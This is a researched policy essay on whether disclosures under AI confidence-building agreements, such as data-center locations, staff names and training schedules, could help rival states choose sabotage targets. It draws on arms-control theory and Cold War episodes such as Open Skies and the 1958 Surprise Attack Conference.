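# Can Disclosures About AI Programs Help Saboteurs Choose Targets?

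## Why could information meant to reassure a rival also help it attack?

Confidence-building measures are steps, such as data exchanges and visits, that states take to show each other they are not preparing something threatening. Governments have long used them for armies and nuclear weapons. Researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI), where the fear is that one country will secretly race ahead. Many of these measures consist mainly of sharing information, and the information that reassures a rival may also help it plan an attack.

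In a fictional example, State A trains its largest AI models in five data centers, the buildings that house the computer chips. State B suspects that A has a sixth, hidden one, so A sends B the five addresses and the number of chips at each. B's analysts compare the list with satellite pictures and with what they know of A's chip purchases. The figures match, and B is reassured. Two years later, B has a new government whose advisers believe A is months away from an AI system that would leave B permanently at A's mercy. Although neither state lied or cheated, A cannot take back the addresses, and B can now use them as a list of sites to strike.

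### Why a state might attack first

B's advisers fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI at least as good as the most capable people at most mental work. AGI could help build its successors, so a small lead might quickly become very large. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the feared end point as a "decisive strategic advantage", in which the holder gets its way in every field of power and can keep that position indefinitely. A state facing such a rival might worry about its survival.

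This gives B a reason to act early if it can disrupt A's program today but could not do so next year. An attack meant to stop a rival's program before it yields a decisive capability is preventive sabotage, whether covert or open. B could still attack if it were wrong about the danger. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, since its holder would have to blunt nuclear retaliation, but they argue that a strong enough perception of threat could still tempt a government into preventive conflict.

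Work from RAND, an American research institute, also traces the danger mainly to what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that make states more or less likely to launch a preventive attack. According to a RAND passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first to develop it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage.

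It is less clear which side would strike. Import AI interprets the RAND work as a warning that the leading state might attack to keep its lead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) expect the state that has fallen behind to feel justified in attacking. Both seem possible, so neither state can assume that its rival won't use its disclosures to plan an attack.

There are good reasons to doubt that any of this would happen. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not eliminate the rival's program, and that the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. The science-fiction objection is already weaker. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*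 (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. The nuclear objection is stronger, but it applies more to open war than to covert sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter each other by threatening sabotage. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes options short of war, from insiders tampering with a project to hackers degrading a model's training without anyone noticing. Data centers have also already become wartime targets. Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during a wider conflict with the United States.

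Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and the RAND authors at the low one. Perhaps the safest reading is that an attack is unlikely in an ordinary year and considerably more likely in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most willing to risk an attack if it could see that its rival's AI was already improving itself quickly.

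### Why disclosure looks like a remedy

Patell and Guest write that a government considering such an attack may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the rival is on track to get one, and whether the rival would use it to destroy others. They argue that reassurance therefore need not be complete. It may be enough to raise that government's confidence until an attack no longer seems worth the risk.

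Disclosure mainly affects judgments about whether the rival is on track. AI capability, as Rendall and colleagues note, cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can. Two governments can look at the same program and reach opposite conclusions. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one-sided methods such as spying and satellites can show the broad shape of a rival's activities, including its investment in chips and power supply, but cannot reliably show what the chips are computing. Finding that out requires the monitored state's cooperation.

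In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a staged path to halting the development of superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants such a halt. In the second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential descriptions of their most consequential AI systems every year and notify each other before major training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. The aim is to keep either side from mistaking fast progress for a sign of coming aggression.

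This problem is known as the transparency–security trade-off, and Harack and colleagues describe it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Patell and Guest warn that a state's intentions can change once it has overwhelming power, so promises made beforehand may not hold. The same reasoning applies to the state that receives the reassurance. In the fictional case, A judges B's intentions on the day it sends the list, but B keeps the list under every later government. An honest disclosure may also contain bad news. If A truthfully announces that it is about to start the largest training run in history, B learns what to attack and gains a reason to do so.

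### What states would reveal, and what an attacker would need

Proposals for AI agreements call for four kinds of disclosure that matter here.

The location of AI chips is the most obvious example of information that could both reassure a rival and help it attack. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat finding the chips as the starting point for checking limits on training. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Alternatively, the time chips take to respond to servers around the world could show roughly where they are. That method might reveal only a general area, so "location" can mean anything from a street address to a region.

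*Key personnel* matter to inspectors because some violations leave few physical traces. Research into better algorithms, for example, needs no new building. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work for a wide range of claims, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on interviews to check its restrictions on research. To interview the right people, inspectors must first know who they are.

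*Supply dependencies* are the chips, components and services a program needs to keep running. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip and server makers, so that officials can compare the chips a country declares with the chips it bought. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends the idea to suppliers of the many other specialized parts in data centers, because records of those parts could expose a hidden site.

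*Training schedules* would reach a rival through the advance notices described above. A log of past chip use is a milder disclosure. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers keep one so that a verifier can confirm that too few chip-hours were left for a forbidden training run.

The same facts can also help an attacker, who needs to know that a target exists, where it is, what it does, how it can be harmed, and when harm would matter most. Facts that help with any of these are targeting information.

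| What the attacker needs to know | Most direct source | Partial help from |
|---|---|---|
| That the target exists | Locations | Supply dependencies, personnel, schedules |
| Where it is | Locations | Supply dependencies (deliveries), personnel (workplaces) |
| What it does | Training schedules | Locations, if the state also declares purpose and capacity; personnel |
| How it can be harmed | Supply dependencies | Personnel |
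| When harm would matter most | Training schedules | Supply dependencies (delivery dates) |

No single kind of disclosure meets every need in the column. An address alone is of limited use, because many data centers do ordinary commercial work and B cannot tell from the address which ones matter. Knowing their purpose and capacity would let B rank the sites as targets, and knowing a training date would let it time an attack. The yearly exchange in the draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore reveal more together than any item in it does alone. It leaves out the models themselves and their algorithms, but it includes each system's purpose, its hardware, and the locations and capacities of the data centers. Together with notice of training runs, that information would fully meet four of the five needs and partly meet the remaining one, how to do harm.

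Disclosing researchers' names can lead an attacker to a project, and can also make the researchers themselves targets. Hendrycks and colleagues list insiders acting under extortion as one means of sabotage, and a rival that wants to bribe or threaten someone first needs a name.

How much a disclosure helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker already knows or could easily find out. If a building's address has appeared in A's newspapers, telling B the address adds little to the risk of an attack.

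### Who receives the information, and how it could be misused

States can disclose information to the public, to a rival government, or to an inspectorate, an international body that checks compliance on behalf of its members. Who receives the information matters about as much as what it contains.

Publication is the simplest option, but it reaches every government and armed group. A confidential exchange reaches only the rival, but the rival is the state with the strongest motive to attack. An inspectorate has no means of attacking, and it could in principle tell the rival whether A is keeping to the limit without passing on the evidence. However, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who come to confirm the amount of computing hardware in a building could also learn about its vulnerabilities and security systems.

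Once the information has left A, it can do damage by three routes:

- **The recipient attacks.** B uses the list itself, as in the fictional case.
- **The recipient leaks.** B, or an official at the inspectorate, passes the list to an ally, an armed group or the press. The leaker may have no plan to attack anyone.
- **A third party steals the data.** State C, which never joined the agreement, breaks into B's files or the inspectorate's.

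A confidential exchange is exposed to all three. For an inspectorate, the main worries are leaks and theft, and theft becomes more tempting as the inspectorate gathers data from more countries. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expected chip owners to object that location disclosures and inspections would help "spies and saboteurs", but judged the problem manageable because states had accepted similar disclosures about nuclear sites. That precedent is stronger evidence that governments will accept the risk than that the risk is small.

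States that share an inspectorate could still attack one another. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have members disclose their chips to a common technical body. It would also let any member sabotage or bomb the hardware as a last resort, given credible evidence of a forbidden project. Other members would agree not to treat a measured strike as aggression. Scher and colleagues include the clause openly because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and they provide for a review after each strike. Still, a state that joined would be declaring its sites to governments that had reserved the right to attack them.

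### What is on the table in late 2026

Nothing governments have formally proposed goes nearly that far. In September 2026 the G20, a group of major economies, backed a light-touch AI framework from the United States. China and Russia supported it too, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). On 30 November Burnham proposed a more demanding "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, had just warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

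The announcement by the Prime Minister's Office names four guardrails. None of them requires a state to disclose its sites, staff lists, suppliers or training dates, though some come closer to requiring this than others.

Information about the guardrail on public benefit, which includes keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors, would reveal no targets. The guardrail on human control requires that people be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. A general account of how a developer does this is harmless, but a detailed description of how to shut a system down would help a saboteur.

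Openness about risks requires more care. Developers would tell governments and the public what they know about the dangers and report incidents quickly. If a developer warned that a model had begun to speed up its own development, a nervous rival would learn which company matters and that time is short, even if the warning gave no location. An incident report could also describe a security hole before anyone has closed it. Both problems seem fixable by adjusting when developers publish and how much detail they include.

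The risk of helping an attacker depends mostly on the guardrail that has independent experts check how developers manage risks. Experts who test a model remotely need not learn where it runs, but if they enter data centers, the Compact will have inspectors, and with them the risk of leaks and theft. Burnham's office has not said which approach it intends. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

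The Compact is safe in this respect partly because it addresses the fear that developers will lose control of their systems. It would do little to convince B that A has no hidden sixth data center. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British effort needs the United States and China to join. If either country ever wants proof that the other is not racing in secret, its negotiators will have to ask for the more dangerous kinds of information.

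## What does arms-control theory say about the trade-off?

Political scientists developed a theory of this trade-off for older weapons before anyone applied it to AI. Two rivals could in principle avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing to the balance of power it would produce. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals fail to do this because the inspections needed to verify an agreement often reveal too much. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but in their view this is incomplete, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect.

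### The monitor and the builder

The model has two states in a long-running dispute. One might build new weapons, and the other might monitor it. The paper labels the monitoring state A and the arming state B, which reverses the letters in the fictional data-center example, so it is easier to call them the monitor and the builder. They play in rounds:

1. The monitor either takes a costly action, which ends the game, or offers a division of whatever is in dispute. The costly action could be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions, help for a coup or an arms build-up of its own.
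2. The builder decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also means conflict.
3. If the builder accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arming. The investment costs something and has a modest chance of success in any one round.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it at once and the builder can demand better terms. If it fails, the monitor may still detect the attempt, and its chances are better when the builder is open.

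If conflict breaks out while the builder is open, the monitor may also do better, and the builder worse, than they otherwise would. One reason Coe and Vaynman give is that inspectors may include spies who "gather targeting intelligence for limited strikes" on the program.

Without a deal, the builder arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that it does not need to hide the arming, because the monitor already expects it. It stays closed to fare better if the monitor attacks. By the same logic, a country that keeps its data centers secret may simply fear an attack, so its secrecy is weak evidence of cheating.

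### Two requirements that can collide

A deal lasts only if each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. For the builder, this means monitoring must be good enough to make secret arming not worth the risk. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Sometimes the monitor's own spies and satellites are enough, and the two states can make a "closed" deal without inspections.

If they are not enough, the builder has to open up. The "open" deal must also meet a security requirement, which is that the builder's openness must not help the monitor so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

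The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of openness, and the security requirement sets a maximum. When the trade-off is mild, the minimum is below the maximum, and any level in between will work. When it is severe, the minimum exceeds the maximum, and no deal is workable because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the monitor would also tempt it to attack. The monitor may sincerely promise not to exploit what it learns, but it cannot bind itself to that promise.

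The model predicts that if monitoring had no effect on the military balance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and even if the monitoring were imperfect. In the model, fear of cheating therefore prevents a deal only when monitoring itself is dangerous. The appendix extends the result to two states that can both arm and both monitor, which is closer to the situation of the United States and China. In that case, the states cannot make a deal if the trade-off is too severe for either of them.

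### A worked example

A closed deal is possible if this condition holds (the letters are slightly simpler than the paper's):

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right side is the builder's temptation, meaning what it expects to gain from one secret attempt at arming. The left side is what the builder expects to lose. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
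| δ | Value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one round of investment succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of that investment | 0.05 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an investment | 0.1 if closed, 0.5 if open |
| W | Builder's value from conflict once it has the new weapons | 7 |
| V | Builder's value if the monitor catches and punishes it | 2 |
| S | Surplus: the total value at stake, minus what both sides would get under punishment | 1 |

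The dispute is worth 1 per round, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 over the whole game. Without a deal, the two states end up in conflict, which leaves the monitor with 7 and the builder with 2. Conflict destroys the remaining 1, the surplus a deal could save.

The builder's temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (7 − 2) = 0.40. If the monitor relies on its own spies and detects 10% of attempts, the expected loss is 0.171, so the builder cheats. If inspectors raise the detection rate to 50%, the expected loss is 0.495 and the builder doesn't cheat. The break-even detection rate is about 38%.

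An open deal has to pass the same test, using the detection rate under inspections. If openness makes attacking more attractive to the monitor, the values of S and V change as well, because the monitor can now punish cheating by attacking while the builder is exposed. The deal must also pass a second test:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is the monitor's value from attacking an open builder, and N is what the builder gets without a deal, in this case 2. The test accounts for the possibility that the builder expels the inspectors and then arms. That option is worth about 2.44 to the builder, so the deal has to give it at least that much, leaving the monitor at most 7.56 of the 10.

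Suppose inspections help the monitor a little, raising X from 7 to 7.1 and lowering the builder's value from conflict to 1.9. The second test holds because its left side is 9.59, which is below 10. The first test also holds because the expected loss of 0.495 exceeds the temptation of 0.409, so the deal survives.

Suppose the disclosures describe the program's sites so well that X rises to 8 and the builder's value falls to 1. The builder would still have no reason to cheat in secret, since 0.495 is just above its new temptation of 0.49. But the left side of the second test is now 10.40, and the deal fails because the monitor could get 8 by attacking and at most 7.56 by honoring the deal. A builder that foresees this never makes the disclosures, although both states would have been better off with a deal than without one.

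### Evidence from three rivalries

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers.

The Washington and London naval treaties capped the number and size of the interwar powers' large warships without requiring inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and journalists could count them. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces, but a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that such inspections could work.

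Britain resisted them anyway. The Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and that this was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. American officials worried about what Japan might learn about U.S. defenses in the Philippines. The powers never agreed on limits for land or air forces.

The other two cases support the same conclusion. On this account, Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly to protect Saddam Hussein from American-backed plots, and the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count by satellite.

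These three rivalries make up almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause 40% of all arming. Coe and Vaynman claim only that it accounts for "a substantial portion" of failures to control arms. They chose the cases for variety, not at random, so the theory might explain other cases less well. The interwar evidence is the most persuasive, because the same governments in the same years accepted limits they could check from outside and rejected limits they couldn't.

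### Why some technologies are harder to control

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and focuses on two features. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A deal needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Monitoring does more damage when integration is high, because inspectors who come to see one thing will also find other secrets.

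Together, the two features give four situations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to a deal (long-range missiles since about 1970) | Deals that rely on outside observation or tightly limited inspections (warships) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Deals with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" where deals mostly fail (cyber weapons, drones) |

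Nuclear technology is the most useful comparison for AI. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and outsiders can't tell which without going inside. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted inspections because inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

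Vaynman and Volpe concede that inspection data could help an adversary target the nuclear plants themselves. They consider this risk modest because the data does not expose other forces. In preventive sabotage, however, it is the main risk, because the plants are the attacker's target.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, with military and civilian systems looking alike from outside and both armies and companies using AI for almost everything. They suggest that states regulate the use of AI but not its development, though they admit that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be too late if the danger is a rival gaining a permanent, decisive advantage.

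Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about controls limited to superintelligence projects. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that controls on AI in general are unlikely to work, but argues that a project to build superintelligence would be different because it would need the very largest data centers and would not yet be part of the economy. This seems too optimistic, because the companies closest to superintelligence also sell their models to the public and may use the same data center to build superintelligence and serve customers. Katzke and Futerman also note that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less hardware.

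They also recommend keeping this kind of training away from the computers that run military AI. Scher and Thiergart similarly advise building AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites. Separation would protect secrets at neighboring sites and make inspections easier to accept. But it wouldn't protect the AI data center itself, and could make it a more tempting target, since an attacker could hit it without also disrupting the banks and hospitals that rely on ordinary data centers.

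### When rivals accept the risk

Some rivals do reach agreements. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, making them slightly more common than wars between states. She asks when rivals sign, and why some treaties provide for inspectors while others rely on each state's own reports.

Her answer is political upheaval, such as a change of leader or mass protests, which makes a rival's intentions harder to read. Vaynman describes two ways this can produce an agreement. States that used to rely on an informal understanding become less sure of each other and *hedge* by writing the arrangement down and adding light reporting. If states used to expect cheating, they now see some chance that the rival will comply, so they may *risk* a deal, but only with intensive monitoring.

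The 2019 model is used to test whether any deal could work, assuming that both sides know each other's incentives. In the book, each side's beliefs about the other's incentives can change, which helps explain why a deal may become possible in one year and not in another, even if the weapons and the satellites stay the same. The book also accounts for the money and equipment that monitoring requires, which the model leaves out.

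Vaynman's main cases run from the Egyptian–Israeli peace treaty of 1979 to the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, so applying her argument to AI is an extrapolation. If it does apply, upheaval in Washington or Beijing might make possible an AI agreement that neither side would consider in calmer times. But hostile rivals would then make their most revealing disclosures when each was least sure how the other would use them.

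### How well the model fits AI

Two of the model's assumptions fit poorly with an industry that private companies own.

The first is that openness has few drawbacks in itself. Coe and Vaynman treat spending on inspections as negligible next to the cost of an arms race or a war, though they accept that a high enough cost could prevent a deal by itself. In a private data center, inspectors could expose trade secrets and interrupt paid work. The company would bear those losses, while its government would get the credit for the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe describe a precedent in the talks on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, where chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

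A cap on training would also do some harm to the civilian economy, even without inspections. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar case, in which the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easy to check but would have meant giving up cars and trucks. The model doesn't cover such bargains. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* judged in 2023 that states would probably tolerate less of a burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a low priority, but it expected this to change if the risks became more pressing.

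*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. With illustrative numbers, the two can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start.

Private ownership can also make a deal easier. Coe and Vaynman expect a milder trade-off where civilian firms own the sites, the sites play no part in national security, and a free press already reports much of what inspectors would learn. American data centers fit these conditions better than Chinese ones do, but both will fit them less well as armed forces come to depend on commercial AI.

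The second assumption is that arming is a single yes-or-no choice. Coe and Vaynman expect similar results if states can arm by degrees. But with AI, several companies improve their models step by step for commercial reasons, and there may be no moment when a government decides to arm. This makes false alarms more likely, and a monitor that couldn't tell a commercial training run from a forbidden one might raise many. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor sometimes misses cheating but never sees cheating that isn't there. They say that a few false alarms would make little difference, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common.

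Gan's model does treat AI capability as a matter of degree. In the model, chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that breaks out of it can advance. In Gan's example, a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability level, but one that breaks out two years later needs only 5.74 months.

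In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this resembles a rise in λ, the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given round. Doubling λ to 0.2 in the worked example raises the detection rate the deal needs from about 38% to about 93%. It also lowers the highest attack value at which the deal holds from 7.56 to 7.06. An agreement that was safe when two countries signed it might therefore not stay safe. Gan's estimates leave out this effect because they include the resources that monitoring uses but not the damage it does to security.

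Third, and perhaps more important for disclosure, the model assumes that a builder regains its old security as soon as it shuts the inspectors out, because the monitor's advantage lasts only while the builder is open. That is roughly right for facts that expire, such as the date of next month's training run, but wrong for the address of a data center, which the builder cannot take back. The model also has only two players, so it leaves out leaks and theft. For both reasons, it probably understates the danger of disclosing facts that stay useful for years.

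A rival may be able to locate some data centers without disclosure. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that satellites would easily spot the construction of the huge data centers that superintelligence requires, so observing them would reveal nothing new. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also expects satellite images to help, but warns that data centers underwater or otherwise well hidden could be hard to find. If satellites can find nearly all the large sites, two rivals might manage a closed deal about where they build, but they would still need an open deal to learn what the chips inside are doing.

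## What did Cold War governments fear from data exchanges and overflights?

American and Soviet officials argued for more than thirty years about disclosing the locations of airfields and missile silos, long before anyone worried about disclosing those of data centers. Many of the once-secret American papers are now public, so readers can compare what officials feared and hoped to gain with what happened.

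### Why a missile's location came to matter

A state that wants to threaten cities doesn't need secret information, because cities are on maps. In counterforce targeting, a state aims at an enemy's weapons and military forces instead, hoping to destroy bombers and missiles before the enemy can use them. The enemy may retaliate with any that the attacker fails to find, so a list of bases is much more useful for this kind of attack than for threatening cities.

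In the 1950s the main targets were bombers parked on airfields. These are large and fragile, so an attacker needed to know little more than which fields the bombers used. In the 1960s both superpowers put many of their missiles in silos, underground launch tubes built to survive anything but a very close hit. A standard formula gives the chance that one warhead destroys a silo:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

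R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. C measures accuracy, and is the distance from the aim point within which half of all warheads land. Suppose R is 300 meters. An early missile with a C of 1,000 meters has about a 6% chance of destroying the silo, and a later one with a C of 200 meters has a 79% chance. (All these figures are invented.)

The formula assumes that the attacker aims at the right spot. If the attacker's map is wrong by a kilometer, the early missile's chance of destroying a silo falls from 6% to about 3%, which hardly matters because the chance was already so low. The later missile's chance falls from 79% to almost nothing. Exact coordinates therefore became more valuable as missiles became more accurate.

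Missiles on trucks and submarines survive because they can move and the enemy doesn't know where they are. A disclosure that would do little harm to a silo could therefore help an enemy destroy a mobile missile.

### The 1955 offer

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other a complete "blueprint" of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The proposal, which became known as Open Skies, was meant to make it hard to prepare a surprise attack unnoticed.

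*Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) describes the detailed version that American diplomats presented a month later. The blueprints would have covered the strength, command structure and position of all major forces, and included a complete list of military plants and installations with their locations. Both sides would hand over similar information at the same time and check it with observers on the ground. Each could then fly as many photographic missions as it liked, with a representative of the host country on board.

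Soviet leaders objected the same evening. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955) records that Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower the plan would merely help both countries' intelligence services confirm what they already partly knew. Eisenhower then told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who had commanded Soviet armies against Germany, that Zhukov would surely have given a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime, and Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would be reassuring. Neither side discussed the possibility that a photograph taken in peacetime could be used on the first day of a war.

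The Soviet position then hardened. In August the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said only that aerial photography would not work, because both countries were so big that either could hide anything. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) reports that by the following winter Soviet officials were calling the plan a menace that would simply identify targets for the American air force. This is an American summary, so it is weaker evidence than Bohlen's notes, in which Khrushchev complains about intelligence in general and does not mention targets.

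Khrushchev was right that Washington wanted intelligence. In a secret telegram drafted the day before the speech, John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, reported that military advisers agreed the United States "would gain more information than would Soviets" (Dulles, 1955, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*). The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was enthusiastic. Dulles also hoped that the surprise would weaken Soviet propaganda for banning the bomb. Boulden explains that the experts who had recommended the idea saw it as a test. They thought that if Moscow refused, Washington could conclude that it wasn't serious about disarmament and spend more on weapons.

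Washington expected to gain more from a formally equal exchange because it knew much less about the Soviet Union than Moscow knew about the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that anyone with a hired private plane could photograph 99% of the United States, and assumed that Soviet agents had already done so. American planes could not fly far into the Soviet Union without being shot down, and camera balloons drifted with the wind.

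Eisenhower could still have made the offer in good faith, wanting reassurance even though his generals wanted the photographs. In a 1956 letter to Bulganin, he argued that both countries needed to know that neither was preparing a sudden massive attack: "that kind of intelligence is desirable and necessary".

Moscow had other objections too. The plan did not reduce anyone's weapons, and at first it left out American bases in other countries. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested that Soviet leaders also didn't want their labor camps photographed. Bulganin told Eisenhower that he did not object in principle to exchanging military information, but that all states should submit it to an international organization. Coe and Vaynman note that records of internal Soviet discussions are not readily available, so it is hard to know how much the fear of targeting mattered compared with these other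 objections.

Soviet counterproposals would have stationed observers at railway junctions, ports and highways, where armies gather for an invasion, and left airfields until a later stage. The Soviet government may have chosen this order because it feared a strike on its bombers, or because it thought in terms of large armies.

### The Surprise Attack Conference

In 1958 the two sides agreed to technical talks in Geneva on how to guard against surprise attack. To prepare, the United States set up the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), whose members included scientists, diplomats and the air force general Curtis LeMay. In its top-secret report, the group again concluded that the United States might gain more than the Soviet Union from any balanced system of inspection.

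The group also listed dangers for the United States. Soviet inspectors there would have opportunities for sabotage, and they might learn too much. The group thought that even "free access" might have to exclude places such as code rooms, but weapons could be hidden in any excluded area. Later negotiators developed this compromise into managed access, which lets the host shield sensitive details while the inspector answers an agreed question.

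The group doubted that inspection could achieve much by itself, because missiles would arrive so quickly that even unlimited observation would give little protection against a massive attack. It therefore wanted the talks to consider limits on the forces themselves, but the Joint Chiefs wanted to discuss only inspection. Minshull (1958), in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, complained about this to the president's science adviser. National policy called for inspection as part of regulating arms, and added almost in passing that inspection inside the Soviet Union would have intelligence value. Minshull wrote that the Chiefs wanted to recognize only the intelligence value.

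In *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) predicted that Soviet leaders would be reluctant to lose their advantage in military information. The CIA also thought they were not yet convinced that any amount of inspection could prevent a surprise attack, and expected them to insist on arms reductions.

The conference opened on 10 November and adjourned on 18 December without a date to resume. The ten countries taking part never agreed on an agenda. The Press' *Conference at Geneva* (1958) reported that Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, accused the West of turning the talks "into a means of preparing a surprise attack". He said the control posts Western governments wanted on Soviet soil would gather military information for the West.

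Kuznetsov was making propaganda, but the American papers support part of what he said. Officials valued inspection for its intelligence, and the Joint Chiefs wanted inspection without limits on forces. The papers do not show a plan to choose targets from inspectors' reports, although censors have removed several passages from the working group's conclusions. The United States lacked the information a counterforce attack would need. The CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* describes American intelligence on Soviet ballistic missile deployments as inadequate.

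### Photographs without permission

By then the United States was already photographing Soviet territory without consent. The U-2, a spy plane built to fly above Soviet defenses, first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956. The flights ended in May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down the plane flown by Francis Gary Powers. In August an American satellite returned its first film from orbit, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

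According to Time's *Newly released photographs show just how much the U.S. knew*, the photographs eased one fear by helping persuade American planners that the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, did not exist.

They also made an American attack look more feasible. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a limited first strike on Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. New intelligence, much of it from satellites, indicated that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, so a small force might be able to destroy them. President John F. Kennedy never ordered the strike, but the episode is still good evidence that information can both reassure a government and tempt it to attack. In this case, however, the United States had collected the information itself.

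Soviet officials had reason to connect observation with targeting. Coe and Vaynman quote a top-secret 1963 American paper on why Moscow resisted inspections. Its main explanation was that access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information" and help a counterforce strike. This is an American reading of Soviet motives, but the paper was secret, so it was not written as propaganda.

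American officials also worried about inspections of their own country. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. Washington sometimes offered inspections it did not consider safe, confident that Moscow would refuse.

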